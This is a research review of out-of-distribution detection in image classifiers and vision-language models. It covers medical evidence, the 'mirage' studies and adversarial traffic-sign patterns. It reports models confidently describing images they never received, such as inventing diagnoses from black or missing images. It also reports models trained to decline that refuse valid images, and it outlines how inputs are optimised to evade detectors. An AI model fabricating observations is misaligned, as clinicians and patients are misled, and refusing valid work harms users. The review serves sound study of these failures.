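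Other methods measure the distance to the nearest training images or use features from several layers of the network. GRAM, one of the multi-layer methods, checks whether features in each layer occur together as they do for training images. Likelihood methods use a generative model instead of a classifier. The model learns to estimate the probability density $p(x)$ of familiar images, and the detector rejects images for which this estimate is low.

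### Easy and hard cases

In *ICONIC-444* (2026), Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger compared 22 detectors on images from an industrial sorting machine. The networks had learned to classify almonds, wheat, seeds or a wide range of foods. Some of the unfamiliar images showed other foods, non-food objects such as glass and stones, or unrelated scenes and textures. Others were synthetic images that imitated camera faults or corrupted data. The table gives average miss rates.

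| Score | Other foods | Non-food objects | Unrelated photographs | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 68.8% | 60.7% | 57.2% | 62.4% |
| Energy | 59.8% | 48.6% | 55.5% | 53.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 48.2% | 36.9% | 20.4% | 23.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 43.8% | 33.6% | 18.9% | 20.3% |
| GRAM | 35.7% | 19.8% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

The networks had calibration errors below 5% on familiar images, yet a confidence threshold failed to reject most of the synthetic ones. GRAM detected nearly all of the synthetic images but missed over a third of the related foods. It also made some mistakes that a person would not, such as accepting 90.6% of wood pellets on the almond task.

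The inputs that are easy to detect vary with the score and the network. *In or Out?* reports that with a ConvNeXt trained only on ImageNet, the Mahalanobis score accepted every black, white and grey test image and every image of Rademacher noise, in which each value is one of two extremes chosen at random. Plain confidence rejected all of these images. With a vision transformer pretrained on a larger collection, the Mahalanobis score rejected them too, and this combination performed best in the study on natural photographs.

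Even recent models have difficulty detecting unfamiliar images from classes related to the ones they classify. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) describes a CLIP-based detector for CIFAR-10 that missed 37% of CIFAR-100 photographs but no handwritten digits. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues tested one large ImageNet classifier, EVA-02, with 21 detectors on 15 collections. Even with the best detector for each collection, the miss rate ranged from 1.2% for plant photographs to 65.0% for their own set of 655 images.

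Those 655 images come from ImageNet's test photographs. Each is mislabelled and shows something outside the 1,000 classes, such as a small fish called a Denison barb that was labelled as an electric ray. People had already mistaken these objects for known classes, so the 65% figure is not an estimate for unfamiliar photographs in general. The researchers also chose the detector for each collection after seeing the results, which a working system cannot do, so all of these miss rates are somewhat too low.

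Errors in the test sets can also make detectors look worse than they are. *In or Out?* examined samples from 12 common test sets and found that in three of them, over half of the images contained an object from a known class. A detector that accepts a picture of a bat because there are oranges in the background is then wrongly marked as making an error. The paper also introduced NINCO, a clean test set in which every image was checked. Average results improved, but some classes remained very difficult. The best detector missed 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which resemble sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which resemble bagels.

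The ranking of methods also changes with the subject. In *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026), Krumpl and colleagues found that the energy method had an AUROC of 94.1% on the broad food task but 26.1% on wheat, far worse than guessing. Their method, PRISM, joins features from shallow and deep layers before measuring distance. It had the best average across natural, industrial and medical images, at 93.9% against 89.1% for Mahalanobis++. GRAM was slightly better than PRISM on the industrial images.

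### Uncertainty and distance are not unfamiliarity

Li, Lu and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better scores will not fix the underlying problem, because the scores do not measure whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. Low confidence means that the network does not clearly favor one known label, and a large feature distance means that the network's features for the input are unusual. Training a network only to separate known classes does not require it to learn how inputs from other sources differ.

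The simplest example is a small network trained to tell cars from trucks. It labelled many dogs as trucks, with the same range of confidence as it gave real trucks, so no confidence threshold could separate the two. In another example, a network learned to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. This task did not require features that distinguish cats from dogs, and the features the network computed for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, close to guessing.

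The opposite error is to mistake a familiar image for an unfamiliar one because it is ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a good classifier should be unsure how to label them. Li and colleagues found that uncertainty scores separated these photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier would have this difficulty, because its low confidence on the ambiguous photographs would be correct.

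They trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images to find out how much of the error better scoring could remove. Real detectors do not have examples of the unfamiliar images, but even with them this classifier could not fully separate the difficult collections. They call the remaining error irreducible, which is too strong because they tested only a linear classifier on the final features. A nonlinear classifier or features from earlier layers might separate some of the same images, and PRISM's results suggest that earlier layers contain useful information.

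A second part of the error came from irrelevant features. Choosing the feature directions that best separated a particular unfamiliar collection raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by over ten percentage points on average, but those directions made detection worse on other collections. Krumpl and colleagues saw the same thing with a detector that uses sample unfamiliar images to set each layer's weight. It was the best detector on medical images but scored 54.4% on ImageNet.

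### What larger models and extra examples change

Larger models and broader training data reduced these errors but did not eliminate them. On ImageNet-OOD, which contains photographs from classes outside the usual 1,000 in ImageNet, detection based on confidence missed 77.4% of the photographs with a ResNet-50 and 56.2% with the largest DINOv2 transformer. For that transformer, the linear classifier still left more than five points of AUROC unexplained.

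More training data from the familiar classes can make Bayesian detectors worse. These detectors treat disagreement between plausible settings of the weights as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. As the training set grows, fewer settings remain plausible, so there is less disagreement. In Li and colleagues' experiment, detection then fell towards the level of a single network, although unfamiliar objects were no rarer.

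Outlier exposure depends on which outliers the developers choose, and adding an extra class for unfamiliar inputs similarly depends on the examples chosen for that class. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but often failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups or skyscrapers.

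Rozumnyi and colleagues measured the value of knowing what to look for. They used CLIP and similar models, and added a list of names for things outside the known classes. If $a(x, t)$ is a positive measure of the match between image $x$ and name $t$, the score is

$$s(x) = \frac{\sum_{\text{known}} a(x, t)}{\sum_{\text{known}} a(x, t) + \sum_{\text{other}} a(x, t)}.$$

An image that matches "Denison barb" better than any known name gets a low score. The table gives the average miss rate of eight models on the 655 difficult images.

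| Names for unfamiliar objects | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| None | 77.8% |
| General dictionary words | 74.6% |
| Close relatives of each known class, suggested by a language model | 58.6% |
| The correct names of the unfamiliar objects | 13.8% |

With the correct names, the best model missed only 6%. The models' features could therefore distinguish most of these objects, and the main difficulty was not knowing which names to include. This supports the argument that a detector needs information about what is outside the known classes. It also shows that much of the error on these images is reducible for models trained on captions covering far more than 1,000 classes.

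In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) independently found a similar gap while auditing another kind of detector, and describes the work as complementary to Li and colleagues' argument. The experiments measured how a network's features change when parts of the network are switched off. A classifier given labelled examples of the unfamiliar class could use these changes to identify it, with AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00 across 19 settings. Detectors given only familiar examples did consistently worse.

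Balachandran also found that a flawed test can exaggerate the problem. On one collection of documents, a detector scored 0.326 because the memos meant to be unfamiliar had been in the training data. After Balachandran removed them and retrained the network, the score rose to 0.911. Poor results therefore need checking before they count against a detector, but this flaw cannot explain the failures with dogs or fur seals, which were absent from the lists of known classes.

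### Why likelihood can be high for the wrong images

Nguyen and colleagues hoped that generative models would avoid these problems by estimating how probable an image is. In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues found that several such models trained on CIFAR-10 gave photographs of house numbers higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10's own test images.

One cause is the simplicity of some images. In a smooth image, each pixel is easy to predict from its neighbours, and a model that has learned this regularity gives the image a high likelihood whatever it shows. Images of house numbers are mostly smoother than photographs of animals and vehicles. In *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), the CIFAR-10 images with the highest likelihoods are simple ones with constant backgrounds.

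High-dimensional geometry adds to the problem because the image with the highest density can be very unlike the images a model typically generates. Suppose a model describes images as 3,072 independent values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, where 0 is mid-grey. The all-grey image has the highest density, about $e^{1536}$ times that of a typical sample. But nearly every sample is at a distance of about $\sqrt{3072}$, or 55, from the all-grey image, so the model would practically never generate anything close to plain grey.

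Typicality tests are meant to correct this by rejecting inputs whose likelihood is unusually high or low. Li and colleagues object that the result depends on which property the test measures. The grey image, for example, has a highly unusual length as a vector but a typical average pixel value of 0.

Even an exact density model of familiar data may not give the best score for detecting unfamiliar inputs. The ideal score compares two densities, $p(x \mid \text{unfamiliar})$ and $p(x)$, and a model of familiar data provides only the second. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar values come from a normal distribution centred on 0 and unfamiliar values from one centred on 2, both with variance 1. Ranking values by the true familiar density gives an AUROC of 0.855, because it scores −2 and 2 as equally suspicious. Treating larger values as more suspicious gives 0.921. A model centred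 far below 0 would produce this better ranking, although it would describe the familiar data very poorly.

Newer diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps, do not reliably solve the problem. To detect unfamiliar images, Li and colleagues used the denoising error of a model trained on ImageNet as a score. The score worked reasonably well on wildlife photographs but failed badly on textures, which the model could often reconstruct accurately without having trained on them. Apparently, the ability to remove noise carries over to unfamiliar images.

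One recent method, from *The Signal in the Noise*, changes what the generative model measures. It converts an image into noise values and tests whether they look like independent draws from the expected distribution. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, it was the only method compared that ranked any images of house numbers among the few most unusual. The method avoids the bias toward simple images, at least on small photographs.

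Raonić, Mishra and Lanthaler (2025), in *Towards a Certificate of Trust*, use a diffusion model to estimate the joint probability of an input and the system's prediction. In simulations of waves, low probabilities coincided with large prediction errors for four different network designs. Estimating the likely error may be more useful than detecting unfamiliar inputs, since a network can handle some of them well. But the link between probability and error rests on a heuristic argument, and the unfamiliar inputs were more extreme versions of the training waves rather than meaningless patterns.

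### Limits on what a detector can learn

Fang, Li and colleagues proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) that no method can learn good detection for every possible kind of unfamiliar input from familiar examples alone. For example, suppose familiar inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 10, all equally common, and half of the inputs a system receives are unfamiliar. The familiar examples are the same whether every unfamiliar input is 11 or every one is 10, but the best detector accepts 10 in the first case and rejects it in the second.

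The familiar training data are identical in both worlds, so any method learns the same detector for both. If that detector accepts 10, it lets through every unfamiliar input in the second world, but if it rejects 10, it wrongly excludes a tenth of familiar inputs in the first. Collecting more familiar data doesn't help determine which world the system is in.

In this example the two kinds of input overlap, and overlap is enough to rule out general learnability. Fang and colleagues also proved impossibility in some cases without overlap. But they found conditions under which detection is learnable, for instance when there are finitely many possible inputs, no overlap and a sufficiently flexible set of detectors. The theorems therefore rule out a universal guarantee, but a detector could still work well on a known and limited range of unfamiliar inputs, such as black frames from a failed camera.

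### Inputs optimised to pass the detector

Detectors generally do much worse when someone optimises inputs against them. An attacker searching for inputs that raise the classifier's confidence can also optimise for the detector's score. For example, when Enevoldsen and colleagues attacked a detector that uses the largest logit as its score, its AUROC fell almost to zero. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) reports that several other detectors also fell well below chance on some adversarial images.

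Detectors based on distances between final features also cannot flag Feather and colleagues' metamers. Adding earlier layers makes it harder to find an image that evades the detector, because the image has to match more of the network's responses. Tests on natural images or random noise do not measure how much harder.

### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

Suppose a system receives 100,000 inputs, of which 100 are unfamiliar. Its detector rejects 90% of the unfamiliar inputs and 5% of the familiar ones.

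| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Familiar | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

If 100 of 100,000 inputs are unfamiliar, a detector that flags 90% of unfamiliar inputs and 5% of familiar ones will miss 10 unfamiliar inputs and raise 5,085 alarms, of which 4,995 (98%) are false. The detector is still useful, since it cuts the share of unfamiliar inputs among those accepted from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,500. But a person reviewing the alarms will find about 55 familiar inputs for every unfamiliar one, and may start to dismiss the alarms. AUROC does not reflect this problem because it does not depend on how rare unfamiliar inputs are.

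A looser threshold reduces the false alarms but lets more unfamiliar inputs through. In *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl and colleagues recommend also testing detectors with a threshold that accepts 99% of familiar inputs, because rejecting 5% of good products is usually unacceptable. At that threshold, GRAM's miss rate on related foods rose from 35.7% to 54.6%. A detector with that miss rate, given the same 100,000 inputs, would catch about 45 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and raise 999 false alarms, so 96% of its alarms would still be false.

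A smaller share of alarms is false when unfamiliar inputs are common, for example during a camera fault. If 10,000 of the 100,000 inputs were unfamiliar and the original detector still caught 90% of them, a third of its alarms would be false.

Developers can estimate the 5% false-alarm rate from familiar examples, but the 90% detection rate comes from whichever unfamiliar examples they tested. For the same detector, it could be close to 100% on digits and close to zero on fur seals. Conformal methods can turn a score into a formal limit on false alarms, provided that future familiar inputs resemble the ones used to set the threshold. Karzanov and Detyniecki point out that controlling false alarms this way often leaves a test with little power to catch unfamiliar inputs.

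## Evidence from medical classifiers

A diagnostic classifier in a clinic will sometimes receive an image of a disease it was not trained to recognize. In 2019 the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) ran a competition that tested this situation with images from real patients. ISIC (2019) gave entrants 25,331 training images in eight categories, including melanoma, ordinary moles and basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, and told them that the test set would contain a ninth category, absent from the training data, which their systems had to identify.

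### Skin diseases absent from training

Combalia, Codella and colleagues (2022) analysed the results in *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis*. In the main task, 64 teams entered 129 algorithms that used only the images. Of the 8,238 test images, 2,047 belonged to the category the algorithms had not been trained on, according to *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification*. Most of these showed harmless conditions such as scars, eczema and psoriasis.

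The top 25 algorithms correctly flagged only 11% of the images from categories they hadn't been trained on, no better than picking one of nine labels at random. They labelled 47.1% of these images as one of three cancers.

| Untrained condition | Basal cell carcinoma | Melanoma | Squamous cell carcinoma | Any of the three | Correctly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scars | 44% | 8% | 5% | 57% | 10% |
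| Normal variation, such as dark patches | 13% | 31% | 9% | 53% | 12% |
| Inflammatory disease | 36% | 3% | 10% | 48% | 10% |
| Benign growths | 28% | 6% | 5% | 39% | 11% |
| Infections | 12% | 7% | 11% | 30% | 14% |

Feature overlap explains this pattern well. Combalia and colleagues point out that basal cell carcinomas are pink, as are most scars and inflamed patches. Dark patches of healthy skin presumably share their pigment with melanomas. If doctors had decided on biopsies from these labels alone, they might have biopsied nearly half of the lesions of types absent from the training data. The analysis counted labels but did not measure confidence, so it does not show how many of these errors had scores near 99%.

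The entrants knew about the ninth category and tried to prepare for it. The winning team trained on extra images of healthy skin, warts, cysts and other benign changes, yet its algorithm flagged only 1.6% of the test images in that category. Other teams flagged images when their algorithms' predictions were uncertain. The scoring may have discouraged more effort, because it averaged accuracy over the nine categories. The ninth category made up a quarter of the test set but only a ninth of the score, so an algorithm that never used that label could still score 88.9%.

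Combalia and colleagues also asked 18 dermatologists to label images from the test set. The dermatologists identified 26% of the images from classes absent from the training data, compared with an average of 6% for the algorithms. The algorithms did better on most of the known diseases, with the top three recognising 91% of basal cell carcinomas and the dermatologists 70%. The dermatologists' 26% is also low, though they had only a still image and could not examine the patient.

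### The same diseases in different images

Accuracy on the known diseases also differed between hospitals. Without the untrained category, the median algorithm had a balanced accuracy of 68% on images from Vienna and 49% on images from Barcelona. The organisers had chosen the Barcelona images to include more of the poor pictures and awkward cases that doctors meet in practice. Both hospitals had also supplied training images, so the drop does not measure how a classifier performs at a hospital it has no data from.

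Unusual versions of a known disease caused large errors. The top 25 algorithms recognised 82% of moles without a crust but only 35% of those with one. On images from one of the Vienna sources, they labelled 99% of moles correctly but identified no melanomas. Combalia and colleagues attribute this to the different mix of diseases in each source. An algorithm could have learned that images that look like that source's nearly always show moles, which would raise its accuracy in training but make it miss cancers later.

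### Noise, blur and black images

Many newer medical systems are vision-language models, which take an image and a question and generate text. Such a model can decline to answer, unlike a classifier with a fixed list of diseases. Hao and Floresca (2026), in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, tested whether models decline as an image loses its content. They gave each model multiple-choice questions that included an option to decline, added noise or blur to the images in steps, and replaced each image with a black one at the last step.

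They followed an image only if the model had first answered correctly about it, with little uncertainty. If the model divides its probability between two answers, their cut-off requires about 91% on one. Of three models, only MedGemma, a medical model, passed this check often enough to study. LLaVA-Med gave the same answer to nearly every image. Ovis declined to answer about any retinal image, including the clean ones, so a test with only degraded images would have made it look very safe.

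The table gives MedGemma's results at the point where confident correct answers had become no more common than a single fixed answer would achieve.

| Images | Damage | Still answered | Wrong | Wrong with little uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | Noise | 100% | 63.6% | 9.0% |
| Skin | Blur | 100% | 65.0% | 17.1% |
| Retina | Noise | 64.8% | 37.9% | 16.8% |
| Retina | Blur | 16.0% | 8.6% | 1.2% |
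| Radiology | Noise | 84.4% | 17.2% | 6.2% |
| Radiology | Blur | 86.7% | 19.5% | 8.6% |

Given completely black images, MedGemma diagnosed actinic keratosis, a precancerous condition and the first option on the list, in all 346 skin cases. It declined to give a diagnosis in all 256 retinal cases, but in none of them after Hao and Floresca reversed the order of the options. Whether it declined therefore depended on where the option to decline appeared, and not just on the missing image content.

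Correct answers to a black image can also be mistaken for robustness. On radiology questions, 37 of 128 answers stayed correct at every level of noise and on the black image, and for 34 of these the right answer was "no". Uncertainty was only a partial warning of error, since 78.5% of the wrong answers about skin at stronger levels of blur still met the cut-off for low uncertainty. Hao and Floresca cite similar results from the MedQ-Deg benchmark, where the confidence of 40 medical models stayed high as image quality and accuracy fell.

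Unlike the nearly blank canvases that scored higher than chest X-rays, these synthetic images were not optimised for a high score. They are therefore closer to accidental inputs, such as failed scans, although real scanner faults may not resemble added noise or blur.

### Medical questions without their images

An image can also be missing entirely. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed the images from diagnostic questions published by the medical journals *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. The table gives the accuracy of four of the six models tested.

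| Model | NEJM, with images | NEJM, without | JAMA, with images | JAMA, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% | 67.6% | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 65.0% | 84.8% | 74.9% |
| o3 | 80.9% | 67.0% | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% | 37.3% | 69.9% | 68.9% |

Some of this is legitimate, because a good doctor could often work out the diagnosis from the question's description of the patient. Gu and colleagues therefore selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 answered 66.3% of these correctly with the images and 37.7% without them, whereas guessing among the five options would give 20%. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, its accuracy without images fell to 20%. GPT-5 had apparently been using familiar combinations of questions and options, some of which it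 may have memorised.

Without images, GPT-4o scored 3.4% on these questions because it often declined to answer. That is the safest response, but accuracy scoring counts it as wrong. Replacing one wrong option with "Unknown" did not make the models decline more often. GPT-5's accuracy rose by about five points, as if "Unknown" were an easy option to rule out.

The models did use images when they had them. For 40 questions, Gu and colleagues replaced the image with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, which is still far above guessing. It may have fallen partly because some of the new images were harder to interpret.

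### The Mirage study

In March 2026, a Stanford team tested how models answer questions about images they were never given. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) defines a "mirage" as a response that describes such an image without any sign of doubt. The team's test, Phantom-0, has 200 questions in 20 categories, from chest X-rays to licence plates. Each question refers to an image, but the researchers attached none and did not mention that it was missing. Another model, GPT-5, then checked each response for any expression of uncertainty or mention of the missing image.

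The models included GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, they produced mirages for over 60% of the questions. Adding a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most models.

The responses contained a lot of invented detail. GPT-5 wrote a structured report of a normal chest X-ray, and Gemini 3 Pro described a stroke in the left side of a brain. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

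Asadi and colleagues also tested whether invented diagnoses lean towards serious disease. They asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five types of image without supplying any: a chest X-ray, a brain scan, a heart tracing, a pathology slide and a picture of a mole. They repeated each request 200 times. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but diseases together outnumbered it. Frequent diagnoses included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

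The prompt in this test included a false statement that one image was attached, imitating the information some software adds automatically. The results therefore apply to systems that add such a statement but fail to supply the image. They come from one model and do not show how often it would invent a disease in response to an ordinary question.

### Benchmark scores without images

Asadi and colleagues then ran four models on six standard benchmarks, three of them medical, with and without images. They define the mirage score as

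$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}} \times 100\%.$$

The models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. The share ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks, with the medical benchmarks at the upper end.

The mirage score includes correct guesses, which makes the losses look smaller. On yes-or-no questions, a model that is right 80% of the time with images would have a mirage score of 62.5% if it guessed at random without them. One of the medical benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions.

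The share also varied between models. Asadi and colleagues separately counted how many questions each of three models answered correctly without images. The table gives those counts as percentages for the two medical benchmarks that have them.

| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% |
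| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% |

By these counts, Gemini 3 Pro's gain from the images exceeded its accuracy without them, which conflicts with the paper's statement that this never happened. The prompt may explain some of the difference, since naming the benchmark raised the model's accuracy without images.

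The researchers made these counts so they could remove every question that any of the three models had answered correctly without its image. About a quarter of each benchmark remained. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, accuracy with images was only 15% to 23%, and guessing would give about 20%. This probably understates the models' ability to interpret images, because the filtering kept questions whose wording points towards a wrong answer, making the remaining set unusually hard.

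To test how well a model could answer from text alone, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that cannot process images, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large benchmark of chest X-ray questions. On questions held out from training, it scored higher than all the leading image models in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

A model that cannot process images cannot read an X-ray, so its success comes from regularities in how the benchmark's questions and answers were written. The radiologists, unlike the model, had not studied 100,000 of those questions. The result is strong evidence that a high score on this benchmark does not establish skill in radiology for any model.

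### How a missing image differs from a strange one

The mechanism behind mirages may differ from the ones that make classifiers confident about static. Vision-language models generate text one word or word fragment at a time, so their softmax chooses among words or fragments rather than diagnoses. When the image is missing, the network receives only a question much like those in its training data, not an off-manifold image, so logits that grow with distance from the data do not explain an invented diagnosis of stroke. A black image is closer to the synthetic inputs given to classifiers, because the network still has to process its pixels.

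Asadi and colleagues suspect that models learn to answer from the question because this is often the easiest way to a correct answer. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, express this idea mathematically. Let $V$ be the image, $Q$ the question and $A$ the answer. The best model that ignores images has a higher average training loss than the best model overall, by exactly

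$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} - \mathcal{L}^{*} = I(A; V \mid Q),$$

the information that the image adds about the answer once the question is known. Suppose the image always settles a yes-or-no question. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, ignoring the image adds 0.69 to the loss. If the wording already makes "no" 90% likely, it adds only 0.33, so training puts less pressure on the model to use the image.

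Training also normally includes no examples with a missing or mismatched image, so the loss does not penalise confident answers to them. Ordinary classifier training likewise includes no images of static, so the loss does not penalise confident answers to those either.

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) propose that mirages have two causes. A model may answer from the wording alone, or it may form an internal representation of an image that does not exist. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of two open models to separate mirage-like responses from others. This worked better on radiology questions with little text than on longer medical questions, which fits the proposal. But they labelled a response as mirage-like if it closely matched the model's response without the image, so a model that used the image properly could still meet that definition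 when the image confirmed the most likely answer. They leave tests of cause and effect to later work.

### Blank and unrelated images

*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including some newer than those in the Mirage study. It paired each question in turn with its correct image, a different image from the same field, an image from another field and a black image. Five of the ten question sets were medical.

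Their mirage rate is a share of all inputs, a quarter of which were valid, so it cannot exceed 75%. The table also gives the rate as a share of the invalid inputs. With the structured prompt, the model had to classify the image as related, unrelated or blank as well as answer the question.

| Model | Published rate | Invalid inputs answered | Invalid inputs answered, structured prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
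| Claude Opus 4.8 | 57.3% | 76% | 15% |
| Kimi K3 | 68.9% | 92% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.6% | 97% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 73.6% | 98% | 13% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 73.9% | 99% | 81% |

The structured prompt greatly helped most of the stronger models, so they can often recognise an invalid image when asked to check. It did little for some of the weaker models.

The rates for the ordinary prompt are probably too high. The automatic judge checked only whether a response expressed uncertainty, so it would count an accurate description of the wrong image as a mirage. In a similar but not identical test, Ahmed and colleagues also gave their judge a description of the image. They found a rate of 45% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, while Miah and colleagues' figures imply 98%.

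Miah and colleagues also built a detector that uses a CLIP model to compare the question with each part of the image. It let through about 10% of invalid inputs overall. But for chest X-ray questions paired with another patient's chest X-ray, its main score had an AUROC of 0.497, no better than guessing.

Better detectors may not catch a chest X-ray that has been assigned to the wrong patient. A question such as "Is there pneumonia?" makes sense for any chest X-ray, and the pixels may not show that the image belongs to someone else. Checking the patient's identity in the file is a more direct safeguard.

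### Training models to decline

Ahmed and colleagues (October 2026) trained models to decline when the image does not support the question. They first adjusted the part of the network that passes image features to the language model, so that it distinguished correct images from wrong ones. They then trained the language model on each question four times, teaching it to answer when given the correct image and to decline when given a black image, a wrong image from the same field, or an image from another field.

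They applied this to 15 training runs across ten models. The share of invalid images that produced a mirage fell from 45–88% to 3–18%.

The drawback was that the models also refused to answer about valid images. In four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average share of valid images wrongly refused rose from 2.6% to 14.8% (range 3.5% to 25.0%). In the second of two runs of InternVL3-8B, mirages fell to 2.9%, the lowest rate of all, but the model refused 44.3% of valid images and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. At the average Qwen refusal rate, a hospital that sent 10,000 requests, ten of them with invalid images, would get about 1,480 needless refusals.

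Developers can adjust the balance between wrongful refusals and mirages after training by making the first word of a refusal less likely. In one Qwen run, this cut wrongful refusals from 29.2% to 10.0%, while mirages rose from 6.0% to 10.3%.

A further experiment tested which training examples were responsible. The researchers retrained only the language part of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different combinations.

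| Training examples | Mirages, black | Mirages, same field | Mirages, other field | Valid images refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Valid images only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Valid and black | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
| Valid and both kinds of wrong image | 21.8% | 15.0% | 1.6% | 26.4% |
| All four | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |

Training on valid images alone made mirages much more common. Adding black images to the training set removed mirages on black images but left more than 90% on wrong images. Similarly, the networks that learned to reject one style of fooling image could still be fooled by others. A developer who tested such a model only with black images would conclude that the problem was solved.

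The automatic judge counted more mirages than human annotators did, so the true rates are probably lower. The reduction carried over to MMStar, a benchmark the models had not trained on, where mirages fell from 38.0% to 5.2% with almost no change in accuracy.

### What is known from clinical use

Hospitals can send a model the wrong image in several ways. Staff enter much of the information in X-ray files by hand, and *Deep learning models for radiography body-part classification and chest radiograph projection/orientation classification* describes frequent errors and gaps in it. Software that relies on the label "chest" can therefore send the model an X-ray of another body part. *Using Convolutional Neural Networks for the Classification of Suboptimal Chest Radiographs* lists bad positioning and a badly framed X-ray beam as the main reasons staff reject chest X-rays. It also notes that radiographers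 and radiologists judge image quality differently, so some images that one group would reject may still reach a model.

Both papers propose networks that could check images before a diagnostic model receives them. These networks would catch an ordinary hand X-ray sent to a chest model, but they could still label a blank frame as a chest unless their developers add a way to reject images.

In the Mirage study, Asadi and colleagues found that the companies' own chat interfaces detected missing images more often than the same models did when software called them directly. They infer that the interfaces have extra safeguards, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the question seemed to disable them. Ordinary software can count the attached files before it calls the model, and this check does not depend on the question's wording.

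Asadi and colleagues also describe a companion study of a system for heart images. A supervising program in the system compares each model's answers with and without the image. If the answers do not differ, the image probably did not influence them. This check cut the system's mirage rate to zero without reducing diagnostic accuracy, although the individual models still produced mirages.

Much less is known about how often these errors occur in practice. Combalia and colleagues wrote in 2022 that developers had not tested skin classifiers on realistically different data, even for products already available to clinics. Their study used stored images, and the tests of vision-language models used benchmark questions, so none of them measured harm to patients. The classifier labelled 47% of lesions of types absent from training as cancer, but we cannot estimate the number of unnecessary biopsies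 from this figure without knowing how often doctors follow the classifier and how many of their patients have a condition outside its list. That share was about a quarter in the competition, but the organisers chose it, so it may not match the share in clinics.

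## Evidence from transport and security screening

A car's classifier works on camera images, not on files that a researcher has edited pixel by pixel. A meaningless pattern can stop the car only if the camera captures it clearly, the software labels it as a sign or obstacle for long enough, and the car acts on that label. Researchers have tested each of these steps, but rarely all of them together on a real vehicle.

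### Printing a pattern for a moving camera

Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018), in *DARTS*, altered company logos and blank discs until a network labelled them as traffic signs. A camera sees a poster from changing distances and angles, and their software then shrank the relevant part of each frame to 32 by 32 pixels. These changes can ruin a pattern that depends on exact pixel values, just as JPEG compression ruined most of the nearly blank canvases made for CLIP. The search therefore looked for a change $\delta$ that works on average over many simulated views:

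$$\min_{\delta}\; \frac{c}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} F\bigl(\tau_i(x + M\delta)\bigr) + \max(\|\delta\|, L).$$

Here $x$ is the original picture and $M$ is a mask that confines the change to the sign. Each $\tau_i$ is a random shift in perspective, brightness and size, and $F$ is low when the target sign's logit is above all the others. The second term penalises only changes larger than $L$, because very faint ones would be lost in printing and filming. The constant $c$ balances the two terms.

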